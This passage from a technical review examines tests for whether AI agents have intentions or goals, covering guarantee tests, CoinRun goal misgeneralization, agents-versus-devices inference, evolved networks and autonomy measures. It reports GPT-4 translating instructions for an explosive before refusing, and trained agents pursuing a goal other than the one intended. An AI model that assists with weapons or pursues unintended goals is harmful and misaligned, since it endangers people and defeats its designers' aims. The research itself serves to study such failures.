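One remaining difficulty is that the result can depend on which alternative the tester considers. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a donor can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it, so he intended the schools. If four clinics were guaranteed, the first would still be worth more, so he apparently did not intend the clinics. If the alternative is instead to fund nothing, neither guarantee alone would make him switch, but both together would, so he intended both.

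The other difficulty is choosing which outcomes to list. Suppose a student studies for good grades, which will also bring a job. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job too, so it is enough to stop the student studying. If the grades and the job are each worth 10 and the effort of studying subtracts 1, guaranteeing only the job is not enough, because studying would still bring 19 and not studying would bring 10. The job then counts as unintended, although the student wants it as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by listing the sense of accomplishment from good grades as a separate outcome. Ward and colleagues keep the rule that no smaller set of outcomes may be enough to stop the agent acting, so the same problem arises. A tester should fix the alternative and the list of outcomes before the test and report both.

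### Watching whether the agent stops

The calculations above require the agent's utilities and beliefs, which a tester cannot see. The behavioural version replaces them with a comparison of policies:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed in W)

An agent that adopts policy Γ(M) in environment M intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes the policy and no smaller guarantee would. Unlike a revaluation test, which changes an outcome's value or which action leads to it, this test keeps the value the same and makes the action unnecessary.

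Suppose there are no pushes on the board, each step costs 0.01, and the agent can also stay where it is for free. A lamp lights up when the agent enters B2. The tester can guarantee the lamp by lighting it in advance, or guarantee the reward by paying it once, at the third step, whatever the agent does:

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of walking to D2 | Value of staying in A2 | What a planner does |
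|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0 | walks |
| Lamp lit | 0.78 | 0 | walks |
| Reward paid | 0.78 | 0.81 | stays |

The planner acted for the reward, and lighting the lamp was a side effect.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test gives the same answers as the original definition, which is based on the agent's own reasons, under two assumptions. The first is robust optimality, meaning the agent adopts the best policy after every change to the environment. If such an agent switches to staying once the reward is guaranteed, staying must be at least as good as walking, as the original definition requires. A planner that does not notice the guarantee breaks this assumption. It keeps walking, so the tester wrongly concludes that it was not walking to get the reward.

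The second assumption is that the agent prefers its original policy to the alternative only when it gains by it. Without a penalty for each step, walking and staying would both be worth 0.81 once the reward is guaranteed. An optimal planner could then keep walking, and the test would fail to detect its intention. A small penalty for acting prevents this.

Agents that are far from optimal can also pass. Suppose a reactive agent steps east while the lamp is off and stays put while it is on. If the tester lights the lamp in advance, the agent does not move, so by the behavioural definition it intended to light the lamp. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a utility-maximiser. The tester can expose the reactive agent by moving the lamp's switch from B2 to A3,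 because the agent still steps east and never lights the lamp.

### Trying the test on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. They report only single demonstrations, with no counts over repeated runs.

In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. But the ambulance also changes what good advice is, so a model that simply gives the most suitable answer to each question could respond the same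 way.

In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed when the user suggested a banana. As a control, the user suggested an apple instead, and GPT-4 kept hinting, which shows that the change depended on the right word and not on just any suggestion. In a variant where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as the test predicts if getting the user to say "monkey" is a means to an end.

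The last demonstration shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have recognised what the text was about only when the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made GPT-4 prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. To check whether the name alone causes the refusal, a third prompt could mention the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refuses that too, the earlier refusal is no evidence that it intended to teach the user.

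### Moving the presumed goal: CoinRun

A simpler method is to move what the agent seems to be after and see whether the agent follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

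The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

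In this test, counting the coins an agent collects is a poor way to tell whether it was looking for them, because many lie on its route. In *CoinRun*, a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5% (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a more closely matched baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

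Armstrong and colleagues' company also tested a proprietary method that infers possible goals from unrewarded play in the new levels. After a person picked the right goal from two candidates, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

Once a test shows that an agent is not after the coin, further tests are needed to find what it is after. In training, the coin was always at the far right, by the end wall. To test whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy, the part that chooses actions, had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had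 learned to value reaching the wall, and the agent's behaviour showed only what the policy had learned.

Déletang and colleagues used a similar second step in their T-shaped maze experiment. After finding that agent A did not follow the reward, they set the floor type themselves, and the agent's direction followed the floor type in about 99% of runs.

Low reward also has to come from pursuing another goal, not from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks this by also scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal, for example by counting the keys an agent carries in a game that rewards only opening chests. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but doesn't formally specify how low.

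Ward and colleagues applied their definition to these earlier results and ran no reinforcement-learning experiments themselves. In their account, the earlier researchers guaranteed that the agent would get the coin by placing it directly in front of the agent, which still ran to the end. They infer that this agent had not intended to get the coin, but that the agent trained with varied coin positions had, because it did change its course. They note that a full test would also have to guarantee the coin together with other outcomes, which is infeasible in practice.

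This reading goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the agent was never guaranteed the coin. Langosco and colleagues placed coins at random, so the agent still had to go and get them. Placing the coin directly in front of the agent would also be a poor test. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so an agent that was merely running right would stop there too. To guarantee the coin, an experimenter would need to credit it at the start and let the level continue. The published results show whether the agent's route depends on where the coin is, which is good evidence about its goal, but they do not show what the agent does when the coin is guaranteed.

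### Inferring the goal without a guarantee

Langosco and colleagues also tried to infer goals from routes. On a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated how probable a route would be for an agent heading for each possible goal cell, and how probable it would be for a "device" that responds only to what is directly in front of it. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for routes to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 for routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path. The researchers generated these routes by rule, so they were testing the method rather than a trained agent. They add that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

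In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) define intention as the probability that the agent will bring about a suggested outcome from its current situation. They estimate this from observation alone, by counting which actions the agent takes and where those actions lead. In a two-player cooking game, one trained agent stood at a finished pot with a dish in its hands. Its intention to serve soup was 0.505, just above their threshold of 0.5. The figure was low because the agent often left the serving to its partner.

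This measure helps predict what an agent will do, but it cannot distinguish side effects from intended outcomes. The planner on the board lights the lamp in every round, so its intention to light the lamp would score 1, the same as its intention to reach the reward. The guarantee test separates the two because its result depends on what the agent would do if the lamp were already lit.

### What to do with a frozen policy

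The guarantee test works poorly for a model-free agent that has stopped learning. A frozen Q-learner that observes only its own cell walks east from A2 whether or not the reward is guaranteed. Its policy never changes, so by the behavioural definition it intends nothing, however well it performs.

The tester could switch learning back on and keep the reward guaranteed. After enough rounds, the Q-learner will learn that walking only reduces its total reward, and it will stay put. But this result may reflect the training process more than the policy. Suppose a tester retrains the CoinRun agent that ignores coins, giving it the coin's reward at the start of every level and subtracting a little for each movement. It would learn to stop running, and the test would imply that it had been acting for the coin, even though it ran past coins before retraining.

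Ward and colleagues' Γ takes in an environment and returns a policy, so it arguably fits a training process better than a trained network. Testing the training process may be right for an agent that continues to learn in use, since that learning will partly determine its behaviour. If the agent's makers freeze it before release, however, the reward that shaped its policy explains how it came to act as it does, but not necessarily which outcome it now acts for.

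A possible compromise is to include a visible sign in some training rounds that the reward will arrive anyway, so that the agent can respond to the sign after its policy is frozen. The agent might learn to stop when it sees the sign as a fixed response, so the tester should also use the sign in situations that training did not include. A harder problem is that the extra rounds may change the agent's goal, as randomly placed coins in 2% of levels did in CoinRun, and the tester would then be examining a different agent from the original.

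Some frozen agents can still adapt because they carry information from one step to the next. GPT-4's weights did not change between prompts, yet it could respond when told that an ambulance was coming. A recurrent agent may also adapt if it has seen the reward arrive without its help in earlier rounds and keeps its memory between rounds. For a frozen agent without memory, moving the presumed goal is usually the more practical test, if the agent can see where the goal is.

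## Running the tests on other kinds of system

A test that sorts reinforcement-learning agents correctly may rely on a feature that only these agents share. The tester can check this by running the test on other kinds of system. The test gives a false positive if a system that clearly ought to fail passes, as the four-button device did on four measures, and a false negative if a system that does pursue a goal fails.

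Testers can call a result false only if they have some other way of knowing the right answer. Cheng and colleagues used people, who can at least report what they meant to do. Language-model agents are less useful here because nobody can reliably read their aims from their weights. The best candidates are systems so small that the tester knows every part, although even then the tester can't always tell whether the system has a goal.

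### Agents and devices

One way to handle very different systems is to ask which kind of explanation fits the record better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system an agent if it is best described by a goal that it pursues, and a device if it is best described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

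P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

Their test system moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent explanation allows four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the method works out the best steps and assumes that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. It then averages over all values of ε to allow for agents that make few mistakes and agents that make many.

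The device explanation allows rules that determine the next step from the last step and the kind of cell ahead, which can be empty, a wall or one of the balloons. This gives 24 situations with four possible responses each, so there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. The method also lets devices deviate from their rules by chance.

Suppose the system has just stepped east and takes ten more steps east through empty cells. East is always the only best step towards one balloon and never a best step towards the others. An agent heading for that balloon would produce this record with probability 1/11, averaged over ε. Since that balloon is one of four possible goals, P(record | agent) is about 1/44. For a device, all ten steps belong to the same situation, and averaging over its possible responses gives P(record | device) = 6 × 10!/13! = 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore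 87%.

But a device that always repeats its last step would produce the same record. The agent explanation comes out as more probable because it spreads its probability over fewer possibilities. If there were 100 candidate goals, still with only one to the east, the probability would fall to 21%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's assumptions. A tester should therefore fix the lists of goals and rules before looking at the record.

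Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths that an experimenter chose, not on trained agents. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each record's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit. A difference of 2.3 means the record is ten times as probable under the explanation with the lower number.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
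| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Takes 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The path with two balloons favours the agent explanation only because the researchers allowed the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a single fixed goal, the agent's figure was 92.1, and the path would have favoured the device explanation. The method can therefore detect an agent that abandons one goal for another, but it does not test commitment.

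The random path received a 92% probability of being a device, which is misleading because neither explanation fits it well. If every step had a probability of one in four, the figure would be 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the figure for either explanation. If the tester added chance as a third explanation, equally likely at the start, chance would receive a probability of about 95%. The tester should include it because a random agent is one of the systems the tests are meant to distinguish.

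Orseau and colleagues count a system as an agent if a goal summarises its behaviour well, whether or not it plans. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. A frozen Q-learner can be an agent by this standard, although it would fail a revaluation test.

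### Evolved agents with known networks

Simulated evolution produces successful agents whose networks are small enough to analyse completely. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes agents with up to eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. Blocks fall from above, and the agent moves left or right to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. The networks start without connections and change by random mutation, and the more successful agents leave more offspring.

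After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced agents that never made a mistake, and six of these 13 had evolved feedback connections. Albantakis compares a perfect agent that has feedback between its hidden units with another in which signals travel only forwards. The two behave very similarly, but the hidden units constrain each other only in the first, and Albantakis regards this as necessary for a system to be an entity separate from its surroundings. If goals can matter only to such an entity, no test of behaviour alone can reliably detect them. Someone who thinks goals depend only on what a system does would treat the two agents alike, and knowing every connection in both agents does not settle the disagreement.

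It does make it possible to measure where an action came from. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved agents for three versions of the block game:

| Version | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | size 1 | size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | size 1 | size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |

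To find the cause of a motor's state, the researchers looked for the earlier states of sensors and hidden units whose probability rose most given the motor's state, compared with a version in which they cut the link. In one example, a motor was off because a sensor and a hidden unit had both been on. The strength of this cause was 1.415 bits, so the motor's state made it about 2.7 times as probable. Since one of the two units was hidden, the researchers counted half of the strength as coming from within. They then traced the causes of these causes back up to 15 steps.

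Successful agents with one sensor relied more on hidden units than the baseline agents did, both for the immediate causes of their actions and over the whole causal chain. Agents with the hard task relied on hidden units about as much as the baseline agents did, but the immediate causes of their actions involved more units. Juel and colleagues attribute the first result to the need for memory and the second to the need to consider more of the context.

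These results are a reason to doubt that memory, endogeny and complexity always rise together, as Pandžić and colleagues predict they will in agents that plan further ahead. The one-sensor agents depended more on their internal states than the baseline agents did, but the immediate causes of their actions involved fewer units. The evidence is indirect, because Juel and colleagues used different measures and none of their agents learned from reward.

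They also found that the same action can have different causes at different times. One agent moved right at steps 15 and 32, but one of its sensors contributed only to the second move. A score averaged over the record would hide this difference. Finding a cause inside the agent does not show that the agent had a goal, since a hidden unit that only counted steps could also trigger a movement.

### How much a score depends on the task

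Information-theoretic scores may reflect the task more than the agent. One such score comes from *Autonomy*, by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. It measures how much a system's current state tells about its next state when the recent history of the environment is already known:

Aₘ = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and m sets how far back the history goes. Unlike the memory score in the 2026 proposal, which uses only actions, this formula can include the agent's internal states.

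Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared this and many other measures on 97 evolved agents. All of them could follow a winding path to its end, guided by symbols that marked left and right turns. The symbols always meant the same thing in the simplest version of the task, but in the other two their meaning changed between trials, so an agent that used them had to find out what they meant and remember it.

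With the last four sensor readings as the environment's history, the autonomy measure was close to 0 bits in the simplest version of the task and about 1 bit in the others. Agents on the same version scored almost the same, even though their networks differed. The one bit probably recorded which symbol meant left. A tester who gave one agent the simplest version and another a version with changing symbols could easily mistake the difference between the tasks for a difference between the agents.

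Looking further back would not necessarily improve the measure. The agent learned the meaning of the symbols from its environment, so a long enough history might reveal the same bit and reduce its score to 0. In a system with some randomness, the score might reflect only the random part. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because it makes an agent less dependent on its immediate surroundings.

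A causal version of the measure, computed by setting the network's units to every possible state, varied considerably among agents on the same task. The share of an action's causes that came from hidden units also varied considerably, and it did not correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. These measures can therefore detect differences that are not visible in the observed activity, but they require a complete description of the network.

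Success on a memory task doesn't prove that an agent has memory either. In the version with four changing symbols, 2 of the 16 successful agents had no working connection to either symbol sensor and completed the paths by some other strategy. A tester who treated success as proof of memory would have wrongly faulted any memory test that these two agents failed.

### Where the system ends

Bertschinger and colleagues propose Aₘ for systems that the environment affects but that do not affect it. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving out the history and using A* = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ). Most agents fall between these extremes, so it may be unclear whether the system or the environment produced a pattern. Knowing how the two interact can resolve this, except when their effects combine.

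For example, suppose a system has a single on-off unit and its environment is a lamp that is on or off at random. At the next step, the unit will be on if it and the lamp now differ, and off if they match. Someone who knows the lamp's state can predict the unit's next state exactly from its current one, so Aₘ is 1 bit. Without knowing the lamp's state, the unit's current state is no help in predicting the next, so A* is 0. The system and the lamp determine the result jointly, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

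*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by dividing the information about the agent's next state into three parts. The first comes only from the agent's current state, the second is available from either the agent or the environment, and the third requires both. Aₘ contains the first and third parts, while A* contains the first and second. In the lamp example, the whole bit belongs to the third part, which is why the two measures disagree.

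Ingel and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement-learning agents during training. In one task the agents collected food on a 5-by-5 grid, and in the other they memorised and repeated a sequence of actions. The researchers paused learning before each measurement so that the policy stayed fixed. Some of the parts correlated strongly with reward and with how the agents behaved when the researchers disturbed their observations. A tester could therefore use such scores to choose which disturbances to try, then check the agent's behaviour directly.

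All these calculations assume that the tester knows where the system ends. Suppose the repeating agent, which presses the same button as last time in nine cases out of ten, has the two ends of a rocker switch as its buttons, and knows what it pressed last only by looking at the switch. The agent behaves the same way wherever the tester draws the boundary, but its autonomy is 0.53 bits if the switch is part of the agent and 0 if the switch is part of the environment, because the last press then adds no information beyond the switch's position. Treating the switch as part of the environment also lowers the agent's conflict from 1 bit to 0.47, since the log of events then includes the switch's position.

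Bertschinger and colleagues wrote in 2008, in a passage that Pandžić and colleagues quote, that they could not offer "a general method" for drawing this boundary. They thought such a method would have to identify how a system is organised, which for living things would mean formally defining autopoiesis, the process by which a system produces and maintains itself.

Bertschinger later co-wrote *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), which takes a related approach. It treats an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future and whose environment determines relatively little of what it does. This could help a tester compare possible boundaries, but it would not show that the system inside a boundary has a goal.

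### Cellular automata

The boundary problem is hardest in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that passes through four shapes and ends up one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only switch on and off, but the glider looks like an object travelling across the grid.

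*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) defines agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, if two cells always match and each is alive half the time, both are alive with probability 0.5, twice the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The pattern's score is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A larger pattern can be divided in several ways, and its score is the lowest that any division gives.

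Looking at patterns over time helps when gliders collide. A tester who identifies gliders separately at each step cannot tell whether a glider that emerges from the collision is one of the originals or a new one. The tester therefore cannot assign a sequence of actions to one agent, let alone check whether that agent kept its goal. But soap bubbles also meet Biehl's condition for an entity, and Biehl does not define what it means to pursue a goal.

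Gliders should fail a test of intention, and their scores are easy to calculate. Here a glider's next shape is its action, the surrounding cells are the events, and the rest of the grid is empty. Each of the four shapes occurs equally often, so the entropy is 2 bits. The empty surroundings don't help predict the next shape, so conflict is also 2 bits. The previous shape fully determines the next, so memory is 2 bits. No single event predicts the shape, so the glider also passes on endogeny. It fails only because its synergy and local misinformation are both 0.

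A single cell has almost the opposite scores. In this test, every cell on the grid starts alive or dead at random, one cell's state after the first update is its action, and its eight neighbours' initial states are the events. Each neighbour alone provides about 0.025 bits of information on the cell's next state, while all eight together provide 0.74 bits. The union information cannot exceed the sum of the eight separate contributions, 0.20 bits, so the synergy is at least 0.54 bits. The cell does well on endogeny and complexity, but its conflict is only 0.11 bits and its memory about 0.01 bits. Which measures the agent passes therefore depends on whether the tester chooses the glider or the cell as the agent, although the same rule governs both.

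A tester could also disturb a glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, by Randall Beer (2014), identifies which disturbances destroy a glider and maps how the glider reacts to those it survives. A tester can then leave out the destructive disturbances, as they would leave out tasks that an agent cannot do. But a glider that carries on after a disturbance is not committed to its course, just as a marble in a gutter is not committed to the path it follows.

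Bertschinger and colleagues tried their autonomy measure on gliders, simple automata, an agent moving in space and an early computer model of autopoiesis. A 2009 summary of *Autonomy* reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. The glider's memory, like the four-button device's, serves no goal.

### Active-inference agents

False negatives are easier to look for in agents whose designers gave them a definite end state. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) studies such agents. An active inference agent has a model of how its observations arise, and it acts to make them match what the model leads it to expect or prefer. The paper distinguishes reactive behaviour from sentient behaviour, which takes the predicted consequences of actions into account. "Sentient" here does not imply feelings. Behaviour is intentional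 if the agent also has a preferred end state and works backwards from it.

On the board with a reward in D2, such an agent would first identify C2, D1 and D3 as one step from the goal, and then B2, C1 and C3 as two steps away. From B1, which is three steps away, it would consider only moves to B2 or C1. An ordinary planner that looks far enough ahead would choose from the same two moves, so a tester could not tell the two designs apart here.

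Friston and colleagues tested their agents in a grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs to another peg without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Agents that worked backwards from the end state quickly learned to behave efficiently. The puzzle is a good test of looking ahead because some necessary moves seem to undo progress. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves, and the third removes the smallest disc from the target peg. A planner that looked only one move ahead and counted the discs on that peg would avoid this move.

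The results show the benefit of working backwards, but the agent is called "intentional" because of its design, not because of a behavioural test. An agent with a single fixed end state would persevere after a push because it has nothing else to pursue. To test for commitment, the designer would have to give it several equally good end states and let it choose. A guarantee test is more informative than a push test for the original design. If the agent keeps going once its end state is guaranteed, the result is probably a false negative, for example because the agent did not notice the guarantee.

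### What each comparison can reveal

Pandžić and colleagues plan to apply their measures to cellular automata and evolving agents but have not reported results for either. They would first need to say what a glider or an evolved agent should score, because otherwise almost any result could seem to fit.

| Comparison | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | False positive | A device that repeats its last step happens to head for a balloon |
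| Agents and devices | False negative | A method that allows only one goal classes an agent that changes goals as a device |
| Evolved agents | False positive | A hidden unit that only counts steps makes an action seem to come from a goal |
| Cellular automata | False positive | A glider passes on conflict, memory and endogeny |
| Cellular automata | Dependence on the boundary | A glider and a single cell pass different measures under the same rule |
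| Autonomy measure | Dependence on the boundary | The repeating agent scores 0.53 bits or 0, depending on where its switch belongs |
| Active-inference agents | False negative | An agent built to reach one end state fails a guarantee test because it does not notice the guarantee |

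## What a pass or a fail shows

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether an agent has intentions. One may think a Q-learner cannot intend anything because it does not plan, while the other thinks its walk to D2 is intentional because it learned the route by being rewarded there. Repeating the tests will not settle their disagreement, which is about what intending requires.

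### Whether an agent must plan in order to intend

Ashton and Franklin argue that planning is not necessary for intent. They accept that the ordinary idea of intent suggests some planning effort and a causal model of the world, and that a model-free agent seems to have neither. They propose judging the whole policy together with the setting in which the agent learned it. The full table leads to D2 from every other cell because those steps brought reward in training, even though a single entry such as "in B1, step north" looks like a reflex. People also act intentionally without deliberating, as when an experienced driver changes gear.

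On this view, intent depends partly on an agent's history. If the Q-learner's steps have an aim only because it learned them from reward, then an agent that follows a handwritten copy of its table does not act intentionally, and a tester would need the training log to tell the two agents apart.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement-learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, the most basic kind, but attributes action for reasons to those that plan by searching forward with a model of their environment. Butlin had argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, while supervised learning does not. Together, these views imply that a Q-learner can have a goal without acting for a reason.

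*Two kinds of purposive action* makes a similar distinction between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. The Q-learner's steps are of the first kind, since training kept the steps that led to reward. Revaluation tests are relevant to this distinction because only an agent that acts on an expected reward should change its behaviour as soon as the reward drops. They do not match Butlin's distinction exactly, because an agent with a successor representation can pass some of them without searching forward. The door swap comes closer to testing for search.

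Searching forward is not the settled commitment that Bratman describes. Two abstracts from a 2026 conference disagree about whether reinforcement learning can explain planning without that commitment. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* rejects Bratman's claim that forming an intention stops deliberation and moves the agent from choosing ends to choosing means. It defines planning as using a model to simulate future decisions. Because the simulation includes the steps that lead to each outcome, the agent selects means and ends together. The evidence comes from multi-stage tasks like the two-step task, in which people's first choice reflects both the transitions and the later rewards.

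These tasks show that people simulate before they choose. They are less informative about commitment, because each trial contains only one further choice, which gives an earlier decision little chance to guide later behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' push test is more relevant to commitment. Its results favour Bratman's view, since most people kept a goal that a fresh simulation would have led them to drop.

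*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* defends Bratman's side with the case of someone who has to do something costly before Friday. They can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk of missing the deadline rises. People can plan to act early in the week and then do it. The abstract considers three explanations from reinforcement learning: the action was not really costly compared with the alternatives, the rising risk leads the agent to adopt a general policy of acting early, or simulating the early action builds a successor representation. It rejects all three because they treat every decision as a decision about the next step. In these explanations, memory supplies information about the world but does not hold the person to an earlier decision.

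Early action alone is weak evidence of commitment, because an agent may act early to avoid the risk of missing a deadline. Suppose the action carries a penalty of 10, missing the deadline carries a penalty of 30, and waiting from Monday to Tuesday adds a 2% risk of missing it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.9 × (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 30) = 9.4, which is less than 10, so a planner waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 10.3, so the planner acts on Monday. To test for commitment, a tester could tell some agents about the task on Sunday and others on Monday morning, giving both groups the same information. A planner that decides afresh each day will act on Monday equally often in both groups. If the agents told on Sunday act on Monday more often, a decision they made on Sunday probably influenced them.

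### A table that copies a planner

Anyone who thinks planning matters has to infer it from behaviour or look inside the agent. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (2025) reports that people judge agents in mazes by the algorithm behind their moves. An observer who doesn't know the algorithm can still count the actions an agent takes to reach the exit.

No number of passes proves that an agent plans, because an agent could pass any finite set of tests by looking up a planner's recorded responses in a table. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example by Rohin Shah in which two programs play noughts and crosses. One finds its best move by searching through the possible continuations, and the other looks up the same move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the program that searches seems to be trying to win.

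One reply is that the table quickly becomes too large to build. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions. On a 15-by-15 grid, there are 225 × 224 ways to place an agent and a goal, and each of the other 223 cells can be open or a wall, which makes about 7 × 10⁷¹ situations. A table with a billion entries would almost never contain a situation picked at random, so the agent would have to guess. Two directions are often equally good, but even if half of its guesses were right, it would get all of 20 new situations right only about once in a million attempts.

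An agent that passes new tests can't be relying on a table of stored answers, but it may not be planning either. A commenter on the post mentions an agent that follows the right-hand rule, keeping one hand on the wall. It can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, including new ones, without a model. In a maze with detached walls, it can fail by circling one of them forever. A tester can design new tests to defeat every simple rule they have thought of, but an agent may still pass by following a rule they missed.

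### What success on many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their agents receive each goal as an instruction, such as "reach D2, then C2, then A1". The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If an agent achieves every goal up to that depth at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, a tester can recover from its policy the probability P that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

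√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a step east from B2 reaches C2. The tester asks the agent to make ten attempts and to aim either for more than k successes or for at most k. The agent's opening move shows which goal it has chosen. The true probability of reaching C2 is 0.9, so the chance of more than eight successes is 74% and the chance of more than nine is 35%. The best policy therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 9, which gives an estimate of 9/10.

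For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 at a depth of 21 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 2,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely on some goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the estimate is less precise for agents that act partly at random. Cifuentes also notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. For example, two basic sub-goals give 1,024 sequences of length ten, and a goal can include any selection of these as alternatives, which makes about 10³⁰⁸ goals, too many for any table to store a separate answer for each.

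However, the theorem covers any policy, including one stored in a table. A table of good answers for all these goals would itself contain the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Evidence that an agent uses its model has to come from elsewhere, such as the work of Bush and colleagues, who decoded and altered a Sokoban agent's plans.

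The theorem also does not cover simpler agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve single-step goals perfectly even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The theorem does not cover an agent that has learned only to reach D2 either, so passing a few tests on the board does not show that an agent has a model.

### Why many goals fit one policy

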